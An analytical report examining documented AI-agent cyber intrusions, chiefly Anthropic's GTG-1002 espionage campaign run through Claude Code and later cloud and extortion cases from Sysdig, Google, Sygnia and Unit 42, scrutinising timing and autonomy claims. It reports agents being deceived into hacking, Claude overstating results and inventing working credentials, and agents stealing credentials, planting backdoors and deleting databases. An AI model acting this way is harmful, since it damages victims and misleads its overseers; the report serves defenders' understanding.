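Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham cited the group's network infrastructure, its choice of targets and its working hours, which followed the Chinese working day, lunch breaks and national holidays. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. The people behind BRICKSTORM, who did not use agents, kept much the same hours.

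### How the work was divided

The operators built a framework around Claude Code that used separate agents for small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing a password. The agents mostly used open-source security tools, which the framework connected to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

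Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What the agents did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked each target and entered it into the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems and looked for possible weaknesses | Gave the initial direction and reviewed the findings |
| 3. Finding and testing a weakness | Wrote an exploit, tested it and reported the result | Approved its use for initial access |
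| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collection | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to exfiltrate |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the systems, credentials and stolen data | Nothing that Anthropic describes |

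During reconnaissance, the agents worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each. In one successful intrusion, Claude mapped the victim's internal network and picked out valuable databases without step-by-step instructions. At a technology company, it searched internal systems, extracted data and identified the proprietary parts.

Operators could use the records from the last phase to resume an interrupted intrusion or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it wanted. Those teams could then have stayed for months, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did. The same espionage operation can therefore include a fast entry by agents and a long stay by people. Anthropic's timed examples cover only work done before any handover.

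### Where the agents needed permission

According to Anthropic, the agents waited for human approval at three points: before moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation, before using stolen credentials for lateral movement, and before the final exfiltration, when the operator decided what to take and keep. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to do more work.

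In a shorter summary published with the report, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The estimate makes more sense if "campaign" means the work against a single target, as Anthropic sometimes uses the word. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, takes it to mean four to six interventions in the whole operation, which is hard to believe because the operators had to choose about 30 targets and approve exploitation wherever the agents found a usable weakness. At four to six decisions per target, 30 complete intrusions would have needed 120 to 180. The real number was probably lower, since most attempts failed and may never have reached the later approval points.

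In Anthropic's example, the operator approved using an exploit to gain access only after the agents had written it and tested it against the target. An alert defender might have noticed the test before any human authorised the break-in.

Klein told *The Wall Street Journal* that the operators' typical replies at these points ranged from "Yes, continue" to "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" (Technology Magazine, 2026). Such replies take seconds to type, although reading the findings first takes longer.

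Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every class of actor the company investigated. Humans still set the targets and reviewed what the agents exfiltrated.

### Two timed examples

In Anthropic's first example, the agents scanned the target's systems, found a flaw, researched it, and wrote and tested an exploit. After the operator approved, they gained initial access and began exploring the internal network. This took 1 to 4 hours of agent work and 2 to 10 minutes of the operator's time.

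In the other example, the agents extracted data from a database. They logged in with stolen credentials, worked out how the database was organised and copied account details. They also created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. This took the agents 2 to 6 hours, plus 5 to 20 minutes for the operator to review the findings and approve the final exfiltration.

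The table gives the operator's share of the combined time, first with the shortest durations and then with the longest.

| Work | Agents | Operator | Operator's share, shortest times | Operator's share, longest times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 2 / 62 = 3.2% | 10 / 250 = 4.0% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 5 / 125 = 4.0% | 20 / 380 = 5.3% |

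These shares of roughly 3% to 5% are based on the assumption that short reviews followed short runs, which Anthropic doesn't confirm. If a ten-minute review followed a one-hour run, the operator's share would be 10 / 70, or about 14%. If a two-minute review followed a four-hour run, it would be less than 1%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it took the ranges from logs or how many intrusions they cover.

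Anthropic estimates that humans contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort and that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This estimate covers the whole campaign, including the first phase, in which the operators did nearly everything. The human shares in the table are smaller because they come from two timed stretches of work in which the agents were busy almost throughout.

The unit may differ too. Graham described the 80% to 90% as a share of the campaign's tasks, which can be very different from a share of the time. In the database example, Anthropic lists nine steps for the agents and two for the operator, so the operator did 18% of the steps in about 4% to 5% of the time. In the exploitation example, it lists 14 steps for the agents and two for the operator, so the operator did 12.5%. Both shares fall within the 10% to 20% that Graham's figure leaves for the operator, although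 Anthropic doesn't say that it counted this way. A share of tasks also depends on how finely they are divided, since splitting each agent step in two would raise the agents' share without changing what anybody did.

None of these figures seems to include the work of building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the system and needed the most human work. If building it took a hypothetical 600 hours, that would be 20 hours per target across 30 targets, far more than the minutes spent on reviews. If the group reused the framework on 300 targets, the average would fall to two hours. The framework might therefore have saved little labour on the first few targets and a great deal on later ones.

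### No time for a whole intrusion

Anthropic does not give the elapsed time of any complete intrusion. The two examples add up to 3 to 10 hours of agent work and 7 to 30 minutes of review, but this sum is a poor substitute because it leaves out most of the search for credentials and the lateral movement, and the examples may come from different victims. It may also leave out the time that finished work spent waiting for an off-duty operator.

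Other details in Anthropic's account suggest that some intrusions took longer than ten hours. For example, Claude kept track of its work across sessions that spanned several days. The dates put only a loose upper limit on an intrusion's length. If the first confirmed offensive activity came at most 14 days before detection, and Anthropic had shut the group out by the end of its ten-day investigation, the offensive work it observed on Claude lasted no more than about 24 days. A single intrusion could have taken anywhere from an afternoon to three weeks of that period.

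Anthropic also doesn't report how long a human team would have needed. It writes in its summary that Claude did the reconnaissance in a fraction of the time a team would have taken, and that the whole job would have taken people "vast amounts of time", but it gives no number for either claim.

Graham gave Anthropic's preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, and Klein also told CyberScoop that the work would have taken about ten people. This is an estimate of labour, which isn't enough to calculate a speed-up. If ten people would have finished in two weeks and the agents also took two weeks, the group would have saved most of its labour costs but no time.

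Klein went further in an interview with VentureBeat, saying that "what took months now takes days". He did not say which intrusion he was describing or when the period he was measuring began and ended. VentureBeat also writes that campaigns of three to six months shrank to 24 to 48 hours, but neither figure is in Anthropic's report. The article attributes the phrases "10-15 skilled operators" and "months of preparation" to the report, which contains neither. The figure of 24 to 48 hours should not count as a measurement of GTG-1002.

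### What the request rate measures

At the campaign's peak, the framework sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic treats this as proof that the model was working autonomously rather than answering a person's questions one by one. Nobody types that fast, so the rate is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but it doesn't show how long an intrusion took.

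One reason is that the rate counts requests from all the agents together. Suppose the framework ran 60 agents on 30 targets and each agent sent a request every 20 seconds. The total would be 60 / 20 = 3 requests per second, but the work on each target would advance by only one request every ten seconds. Some of those requests would also go to failed attempts or to repeating a scan with different settings.

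The peak request rate may also have been brief. At three requests per second, 5,000 requests take about 28 minutes, so the agents could have worked at that pace for half an hour and then sat idle until the operator approved the next stage.

The request rate also doesn't show how long a person would have taken, because people don't carry out intrusions by sending requests to a model. An experienced intruder might run one familiar command where an agent needs 20 requests to choose a tool, read its output and correct a mistake. Comparing requests per second with a person's typing speed would make an agent that wasted more steps look faster.

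Anthropic's summary originally gave the peak request rate as "thousands of requests per second". The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original wording implied a rate hundreds of times higher. Technology Magazine repeated the original figure in January 2026, and Lee, who works at the security training organisation SANS, also used it after the December hearing. Lee compared that rate with the two weeks before detection and concluded that the problem was the ratio between them.

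### Credentials that did not work

Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham told Congress that the checking made the operation less effective. Anthropic has not published an error rate or how long the checking took.

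Reviews of 2 to 10 minutes seem too short for the careful checking that was needed. If Claude reported 20 credentials and an operator spent three minutes testing each, the review would take an hour, six times as long as the longest review in the exploitation example. The agents' own tests may have removed most of the bad credentials before a person saw them. The operators may also have done some of the checking on their own machines. Anthropic sees only activity on Claude, so its figures might not include that work.

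Some errors are harder to find than others. A login attempt exposes a false password almost at once, though the failure may leave a trace in the victim's logs. Recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public requires someone to know the subject or search for the document. A false report of success could be worse, because an operator who believed it might approve the next stage and waste several hours of agent work.

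### The dispute over the report

The report drew criticism from security researchers within a day. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that defenders can search for on their own systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them.

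Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers, and agreed that the campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques. Private sharing can help those organisations protect themselves, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's word. MITRE ATT&CK now has an entry for the campaign, but it is based on Anthropic's account and does not independently confirm it.

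Publishing the indicators would have helped outsiders confirm that the intrusions happened, but might not have shown how quickly they happened. Outsiders would need a dated record of at least one intrusion to judge its speed, including the agents' actions, the approvals and the waiting time in between. Anthropic could publish such a record without naming the victim.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that other critics thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the AI's independence and played down the human part. Klein acknowledged to CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and still needed a human operator. Yet Anthropic's summary describes it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". That description is easier to defend for the hours when the agents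 were running than for the whole project, which included building the framework and checking the results.

Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's autonomy have also shifted. In August 2025, Klein said Claude carried out the GTG-2002 extortion operation "end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic said humans had been "very much still in the loop" in that operation, in contrast to GTG-1002. The minutes humans spent on review and the number of approvals they gave are more useful evidence of their involvement than either description.

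Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, praised Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done anyway, or how often humans had stepped in. The role of standard tools matters for the timed examples because the agents relied on ordinary scanners. If a scanner takes up 45 minutes of a one-hour run, a person using the same scanner would also wait 45 minutes. The agent could save time only on the remaining 15, mainly by reading the results faster and starting the next step at once.

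Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that Claude gave the attackers speed and scale but found their choice of model odd, because a Chinese state group could have used a private model that no American company was monitoring. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that the group used an American model because it was the best available. The group also sent its traffic through a network built to disguise its origin, which fits poorly with wanting to be seen. But if Saade is right, the campaign is weak evidence of how fast a spy who wanted to stay hidden would let agents work.

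## Three cloud intrusions: eight minutes, six hours and 72 hours

Anthropic never published how long a complete GTG-1002 intrusion took. Three later disclosures give durations of eight minutes, under six hours and 72 hours. All three intrusions took place in cloud systems, where companies rent computers and storage from a provider instead of running their own. The durations don't show which intruder was fastest, because each security company timed a different piece of work.

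### Why a cloud account can fall quickly

Suppose Tarnfield Pumps closes its server room and moves everything to AWS. Its administrators manage the company's systems by sending requests through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can send to another. One request lists the company's databases, another copies a file, and a third starts a new machine.

This arrangement suits a language model because the API takes and returns text in a predictable format, so an agent has no screens to interpret. The commands are also the same for every AWS customer, and Amazon documents them publicly. The FortiGate operator's AI-written plans failed when a network wasn't set up as expected. Cloud accounts differ too, mainly in their names and permissions, but an agent with the right access can look those up through the API.

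A single access key, a pair of codes that a program presents in place of a username and password, can also give an intruder broad access. In Tarnfield's old network, the intruder had to get from the gateway to the file server. In the cloud, one key might open both the drawings and the backups. If it doesn't, it may let the intruder take on a role, a set of permissions that an approved user can borrow temporarily, and lateral movement can then take a single request. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) found that every intruder who got past the edge of a cloud environment had relied on valid accounts and misused credentials.

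A cloud service usually answers a request within seconds, so the time between requests depends mostly on how long the attacker takes to choose the next one. Suppose each answer takes 2 seconds. A model that needs 6 seconds to read the answer and choose the next request gets through 60 steps in eight minutes (480 / 8). A person who needs 58 seconds gets through eight (480 / 60). A script written in advance has no choices to make and could get through 240 (480 / 2). Very fast activity in a cloud account is therefore good evidence of automation, but the automation may not involve a language model.

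The same design also helps defenders. A cloud provider can record the time of each request and the identity that made it, so investigators can time some cloud intrusions to the minute. By contrast, many of the appliances in the BRICKSTORM cases kept almost no useful records. A defender can also disable a stolen key with one request if somebody notices the theft.

### Administrator rights in eight minutes

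Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe an intrusion into an AWS account that their company, Sysdig, observed on 28 November 2025. They reconstructed it from the account's activity log.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The intruder takes a working key from storage that the victim had left open to the public |
| 0:06 | After looking around, the intruder fails to take on two administrator roles but obtains three other roles |
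| 0:08 | The intruder alters a program already in the account and uses it to get an administrator's access |
| 0:11 | The intruder creates a new administrator |
| 0:58 | The intruder starts using AI models at the victim's expense |
| 1:05 to 1:35 | The intruder searches widely through stored secrets, databases and other services |
| 1:42 | The intruder tries to start powerful machines for AI work and gets one, then shuts it down after five minutes |
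| 1:51 | The intruder loses access |

The eight minutes run from the theft of the key to the intruder gaining administrator rights. They exclude the search for the open storage, which could have taken minutes or weeks. The intruder had been looking for storage whose name suggested AI tools and may have attacked whichever company turned up, so this multi-stage intrusion may not have been targeted.

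Administrator rights were also only a means to something else. Brucato and Clark could not establish what the intruder wanted, though they suggest the aim may have been to train a model or resell the computing power. The time to objective was 58 minutes if the goal was to use the victim's AI models, or 1 hour and 42 minutes if it was to get a powerful machine, which the intruder gave up almost at once. The intruder also collected secrets, source code and internal files, but the timeline does not show when that theft ended.

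Some of the delay was unrelated to how fast the intruder worked. Five attempts to start the intruder's preferred type of machine failed because AWS had none free. The timeline also lists no events for 47 minutes after the new administrator was created. The intruder may have been doing things too minor to include, but the timeline would look much the same if a person had been reading the results and deciding what to do next.

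Brucato and Clark count 19 compromised identities over the whole attack, not just the first eight minutes. By minute eight, the intruder had three roles and one or two user accounts besides the original key. In total, the intruder used six roles in 14 separate sessions and gained access to five user accounts, including an administrator account that the intruder had created. Brucato and Clark add the sessions to the accounts (14 + 5 = 19), but counting each role once gives 11. Spreading the work over many identities made it harder to follow, and the intruder also changed network address with every request.

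### How firm the signs of AI are

Sysdig had the victim's log but no record of any conversation between the intruder and a model. Brucato and Clark infer the use of AI from what the intruder left behind.

The altered program had explanatory comments in Serbian and unusually thorough error handling, and the intruder produced it very quickly. Brucato and Clark think this strongly suggests that a model wrote it. But careful programmers write comments too, and the technique was already public, so the intruder could have prepared most of the program beforehand. The final version contained an administrator's name that the intruder probably learned only after getting in, but adding a name to a prepared script takes seconds.

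The intruder also tried to enter accounts outside the victim's organisation. Two of the account numbers were digits in ascending and descending order. Models sometimes invent values like these to fill a gap, and Brucato and Clark say only that the numbers are consistent with this. A person who copied sample code and forgot to replace the placeholders could have made the same mistake.

The best evidence of AI use is a script for setting up a training machine, which tried to download code from a nonexistent repository under Anthropic's name. Models often make up plausible addresses, and a person would have little reason to invent one and leave it in a script. However, the script belongs to the later part of the attack, so it is weak evidence about the first eight minutes.

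The intruder named one session "claude-session". The name might mean that Claude was running the session, but the intruder was also interested in using the victim's Claude models and could have chosen any name.

A model very probably wrote some of the code. Brucato and Clark also think the intruder used models to make decisions during the attack, but the evidence for this is weaker. An experienced person with a chatbot and some prepared scripts could have left all these traces. Vectra AI, a security vendor, attributes the attack to agents in the title of its commentary, *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes*, which is a stronger claim than Sysdig's "AI-assisted".

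Sysdig was more definite about an intrusion on 10 May 2026, which AI Incident Database's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud infrastructure* summarises. An intruder got in through a flaw in a data-analysis tool, reused stolen AWS credentials and copied an internal database. Sysdig concluded that an agent chose the commands after the break-in as it went along, rather than running a script written in advance. The November evidence is not enough to tell which of these happened in that case.

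### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google's September 2026 threat report, which covers activity from the second quarter of the year, includes a much larger theft. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Mandiant traced the theft to an actor who was probably after money. The actor broke into an organisation's cloud and assembled an agentic framework there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instruction files, then used it to scan for weaknesses and collect credentials.

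Most of the coverage puts the whole campaign at under six hours, but that figure excludes the time the actor needed to get in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* opens by counting the break-in within the six hours, but its fuller description has the actor planning, building and carrying out the theft in that time from a cloud the actor already controlled.

The six hours may also leave out some of the preparation. Techzine's *Google* describes the instruction files as preconfigured playbooks, so the actor, or someone else, had written down how to run such a campaign before this one began. If that took two weeks of trial and error, the six hours are only the time needed to launch another campaign with a tested method. The GTG-1002 timings also seem to exclude the time spent building the framework. But the six hours are the more relevant figure for a criminal who plans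 to repeat the theft every week.

By the end of the six hours, the actor had thousands of third parties' credentials. The actor used the breached organisation's cloud mainly as a base, and the traffic looked legitimate because it came from that organisation's addresses. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called the case a "mass exploitation campaign" in a statement to The Hacker News (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). The intrusion was at most partly targeted. The actor may have chosen the first organisation deliberately, but the agents then collected credentials from many others.

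For each of those others, the theft of a credential is closer to the start of an intrusion than to the end, because someone still has to use it, find out what it gives access to and take something of value. If the actor collected 3,000 credentials, an invented number that fits "thousands", the average would be 500 an hour. That would be a rate of possible first footholds, like the FortiGate operator's 16 firewalls a day. The agents may also have harvested the credentials much faster than that, since the six hours include planning and building. If planning and building took five hours, the agents collected all 3,000 credentials in the remaining hour.

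As in the FortiGate campaign, ordinary scripts could have done the mass scanning, so the AI probably saved more time in preparing the campaign and keeping it running than in the scanning itself. According to ITPro, the agents managed the scanning, fixed problems and rotated network addresses without manual intervention. With conventional tools, a scan that fails overnight may not resume until the operator wakes up.

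The evidence of AI use is stronger here than in the Sysdig case. Google identifies the parts of the framework, including the instructions the agents followed, so its conclusion does not depend on the style of the code.

Google nevertheless wrote in the same report that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. The two statements are compatible if "fully autonomous" means that the AI does everything from choosing the target onwards. In this case, the actor had a foothold before assembling the framework, and then gave it a prompt and instructions. SiliconANGLE also describes an alleged Chinese espionage group that used Gemini to design software to run the early stages of an intrusion unaided. The project did not get past development, and Google shut down the assets behind it.

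The September statement was out of date within ten weeks. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google and Mandiant had found a framework exploiting flaws without human input, although the software makers had already issued patches. Google titled its November report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

Intruders can also run their own model on a compromised cloud. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group it links to China, put open-weight models, which anyone can download, on victims' cloud systems. No AI developer can monitor the prompts to such a model. Anthropic could time parts of GTG-1002's work only because the group used Claude. If similar campaigns use private models, investigators may have only the victims' logs.

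### A company's cloud in 72 hours

The longest time, 72 hours, comes from Sygnia, an Israeli incident-response company that published its findings in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, a lone intruder set out to extort a company that used AWS. The intruder obtained an access key through weaknesses in an internet-facing application, then used AI-assisted or agentic workflows for four tasks at once.

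One task was to look for more passwords and keys in stored files, databases and AWS's services for storing secrets. Another was to create new accounts and other ways back in. The third, carried out at the same time, was to copy data out of the company's databases. The fourth was to disrupt services, for example by blocking access to stored files or scaling running services down to zero, to show the victim what the intruder could do.

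Running the tasks side by side could save a lot of time even if none of them went faster. If each of the four took 72 hours, they would take 288 hours one after another but only 72 side by side. The real saving would be smaller because the tasks depend on each other's results. For example, the intruder can't copy a database until the search has found a key that opens it.

Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a summary of the findings, times the intrusion from initial access to broad compromise of the cloud. By then, the intrusion had spread through the company's applications, its source code systems and the automated systems that deploy new software. "Broad" is a matter of judgement. Sysdig's timing stopped when the intruder gained administrator rights. The intruder in this case might have gained them within the first hour and still have needed three days to reach everything else.

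Reports differ on how the extortion ended. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* reports that the intruder successfully extorted the victim, and *One Hacker, 72 Hours, and an Extorted AWS Environment* (2026), from the security vendor Secure.com, mentions a payout. *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, refers only to an extortion attempt. The 72 hours measure the spread through the cloud, so if the victim did pay, the intruder may have taken longer than that to get the money.

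Most of the coverage compares the operation with "weeks" of human work. In the fullest version, ThaiCERT says an operation of this size and complexity would normally take one person several weeks. This is an estimate based on professional experience. Nobody timed a person doing the same work in the same account, and the coverage gives no breakdown by task. Incident responders see many intrusions, so their estimate deserves some weight, but "several weeks" is vague. Extortion gangs also often divide the work, and four people could have run the four tasks in parallel without AI.

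Working hours could also account for most of the difference between two weeks and 72 hours. Two weeks of eight-hour workdays come to 80 hours, so an agent that worked no faster than a person, but without stopping, could do the same work in a little over three days.

The intruder in the Sygnia case also benefited from gaps in the victim's monitoring, identity controls and incident preparation, which Infosecurity Magazine notes. A better-defended company might have slowed the intruder or stopped the attack. In the Sysdig case, the intruder lost access in under two hours, which ruled out a 72-hour campaign.

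According to Sygnia, quoted by OODA Loop, AI accelerated reconnaissance, tool development, putting commands together and adapting to the victim's environment. Adaptation is the most interesting of these because the FortiGate operator kept failing at it a few months earlier. Easier access to information in a cloud account, a more skilled operator and a better model may each explain part of the improvement.

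Headlines can obscure how sure Sygnia was that the intruder used AI. Elektrine lists three signs of AI use: scripts the intruder had written, structured reports and highly parallel activity. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* describes the intruder as "apparently" using AI workflows. Parallel activity points to AI only if the intruder was alone, and even then ordinary scripts could produce some of it. The structured reports are more suggestive, because people seldom write tidy reports during a break-in, and GTG-1002's agents routinely documented their work.

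Avi Dayan, Sygnia's vice president of incident response, said the intrusion stood out for how fast the intruder moved after getting in and how much happened in a short time. That observation holds whether or not an agent chose the steps.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes another intrusion with nearly the same reported time. Intruders used language models to automate credential collection and went from a developer's own computer to full control of the cloud in less than 72 hours. The intruder Sysdig described also ended with administrator rights, but started with a key that already worked inside the cloud account. The work needed to get such a key may explain much of the difference between eight minutes and nearly three days.

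| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS account, November 2025 (Brucato and Clark at Sysdig) | Theft of a working key | Administrator rights | 8 minutes | Moderate for AI-written code, weak for AI decisions; inferred from scripts and invented details |
| Mass credential theft, second quarter of 2026 (Google) | Start of planning, after the break-in | Theft of thousands of third-party credentials | Under 6 hours | Strong; Google identified the chatbot, prompt and instruction files |
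| Extortion of an AWS customer, published July 2026 (Sygnia) | Initial access | Broad control of the company's cloud | About 72 hours | Moderate; inferred from scripts, structured reports and parallel activity |

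## A ransom attack on a company network in under ten hours

On 2 September 2026, Unit 42, the threat research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who used AI agents to get through a company's network and into its cloud in less than ten hours. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* estimates that people would normally need around two weeks. Unit 42 had responded to the incident and dealt with the attacker in the ransom negotiations, so it had both the attacker's own account and the traces on the victim's systems.

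Much of the press called the case ransomware. *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared versions of Unit 42's text and found that Unit 42 had also used the term at first but corrected it the next day. The attacker wanted a ransom, but Unit 42 mentions no encryption. It also doesn't say what the attacker threatened to do or whether the company paid.

### From a public web service to the company's AI

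The attacker broke in through a web service that anyone on the internet could reach, then tunnelled into the company's internal network. An agent then mapped the network's services, the small programs that together run the company's applications.

Other agents searched the company's code repositories, which hold the source code of those programs, for passwords and access tokens. Developers sometimes write these into the code because it is the easiest way to let one program log in to another, but anyone who can read the code can then use them.

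The attacker used some of the tokens to open the company's secrets store, a system meant to keep passwords out of the code, and took master administrator credentials from it. A secrets store makes careless leaks less likely, but it also puts most of what an intruder needs in one place.

The attacker then abused the build system, which tests new code and installs it on the company's machines. Build systems often need cloud access to do this, and they run whatever steps their users define. The attacker defined steps that copied out the company's cloud access keys.

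With those keys, the attacker could run AI models on the company's account in later stages of the attack. This billed the company and hid the attacker's requests among its normal AI traffic. The intruder in Sysdig's eight-minute case had also run models at the victim's expense.

Unit 42 gives a duration for the whole sequence but not for each stage. Its ten-hour timeline includes the break-in, so it probably starts at or just before initial access. It ends with the takeover of the AI services and doesn't include the negotiations or the work of choosing the company and building the agents' software.

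Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42, had described what appears to be the same case at a briefing during the investigation. According to CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, the attacker exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses in under ten hours, and Rubin thought this would once have taken at least ten days. The published account instead lists more than 50 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which is a very different claim because an intruder can use a dozen techniques on one machine. It also estimates that people would have needed around two weeks, so the comparison with human speed is best read as a rough professional judgement.

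### Shorter pauses between steps

When a person runs an intrusion, the computers are idle for much of the time while the operator reads several pages of scan output, looks up an unfamiliar product, decides what to do and types the next command. According to Unit 42, the attacker's agents read the raw output of their tools and quickly went on to the next step.

Suppose an intrusion takes 120 sequential steps, and the computers need two minutes to run each one. That is four hours of machine time, whether a person or an agent is in charge. A person who takes ten minutes to decide on each step adds 20 hours, for a total of 24 hours, or three eight-hour days. An agent that takes 30 seconds per decision adds one hour and finishes in five. Making the agent decide twice as fast would save only another half hour, because four of the five hours are machine time.

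Running several agents at once also saves time, though here, as in the Sygnia case, some tasks had to wait for others. The attacker had to find a token before opening the secrets store, but several agents could search different repositories at the same time. Cornelißen, working from a diagram in Unit 42's account, describes one agent that sorted the stolen credentials and identified what each one opened, while several others tested access to the cloud, the build system and other services in parallel.

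The agents passed information to each other in structured text files. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and a new session doesn't automatically include what happened in the last one. A file that lists the mapped systems and working passwords lets the new session continue without repeating the search. Human teams keep notes for the same reason, but people have to stop other work to write and read them.

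Unit 42 later measured the time between commands in other intrusions. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks campaigns in which attackers used agents to automate their work. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026, in each of which a person provided the initial access before an agent took over. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds with a person in control and 1.4 seconds with an agent. The human gap was about 17 times as long, which The Jerusalem Post reported as "1600% faster" in *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*.

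Like GTG-1002's request rate, this ratio doesn't show how long the intrusions took, because the median gap can be 1.4 seconds even if some gaps last for hours. One campaign that Faisal describes involved more than 8,000 commands over 12 days. At 1.4 seconds apart, 8,000 commands would take just over three hours, so longer gaps must have filled nearly all of the 12 days. In a shorter attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or roughly one every 10.5 seconds.

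A gap of 1.4 seconds is also very short for a model to read a result and choose the next command, so the agents probably sent many of their commands in batches.

### The change that the agents could not make

The attacker also tried to plant backdoors in the company's Terraform files. Terraform builds cloud systems from written descriptions, so a hidden change to the files could have restored the attacker's access whenever the company rebuilt its systems. A branch-protection rule, which restricts changes to the official version of the files, stopped the attempt.

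Rules of this kind often require a second employee to approve each change. An agent can write 50 versions of a change in an hour, but it still has to wait for that employee, who may well ask what the change is for. Cornelißen notes that such a rule was the only defence that demonstrably held, and that any team could switch one on in an afternoon. The rule works only while the intruder cannot turn it off, which may be why Unit 42 recommends making it unalterable.

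Losing the Terraform route probably didn't hinder the attacker much. The agents set up other ways back in through login keys, cloud identities, small cloud programs, the restart settings of running services and the build system. The attacker could have returned through any one of these that the company failed to close. Unit 42 therefore advises defenders to revoke credentials, freeze the build system and isolate cloud accounts all at once.

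### The attacker's word and the agents' traces

During the negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that they had used frontier AI models and agentic frameworks made for attacks. The attacker had a motive to exaggerate, because a victim who feels outmatched may pay sooner. Unit 42 did not name the models or frameworks, and Cornelißen reports that The Register asked about them and got no answer.

Unit 42 found evidence of AI use beyond the attacker's statement, so Cornelißen goes too far in concluding that the case for AI rests on that statement alone. Unit 42 observed parallel calls to several AI models, the files of notes passing between agents and sessions, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. The calls are the strongest evidence, since a conventional hacking tool doesn't need to call a language model. The notes resemble the records that GTG-1002's agents kept.

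These traces make it very likely that the attacker used agents, but they don't show how many of the decisions the agents made. Unit 42 has not published the logs that would show this. It also has a commercial interest in the answer, and its account ends by promoting a service against AI-driven attacks.

Unit 42's diagram shows a person in charge of the attack, though Unit 42 writes in its opening sentence that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously". According to Cornelißen, the attacker set the objectives, judged which routes had worked, took over tasks when the agents were blocked and maintained the shared record. The attacker also told the agents to leave behind an 80-page audit of the company's security.

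The attacker also handled the ransom negotiation, perhaps with help from AI. Sherrod DeGrippo, Unit 42's vice president of threat intelligence, told reporters that criminals now also use AI in negotiations, according to CyberScoop.

Anthropic reported how many minutes GTG-1002's operators spent on reviews. Unit 42 gives no such figure, but the ten hours included any time spent waiting for the attacker's decisions. The attacker was therefore probably available for much of that time, unlike the BRICKSTORM operators, who stopped work at six.

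### JadePuffer

Two months earlier, Sysdig had published a case in which the agent seemed to need even less help. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that a language model ran an extortion attack on a database server from start to finish, and calls it the first documented case of agentic ransomware. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the operator.

The agent got in through a known flaw in a machine running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It collected passwords and keys there and explored the surrounding network. It then attacked a separate server that held the victim's production database, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted entire databases and left a ransom demand.

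Clark gives exact times for how the agent fixed one failed login on the database server. The agent created an administrator account for itself, tried to log in 12 seconds later and failed. After another 12 seconds, it was testing two possible causes. It sent the corrected code 31 seconds after the failed login and logged in 11 seconds after that.

These steps came 11 to 19 seconds apart. Each step responded to the result of the one before, so these intervals are a better guide than the 1.4-second median to how fast an agent reads, decides and acts.

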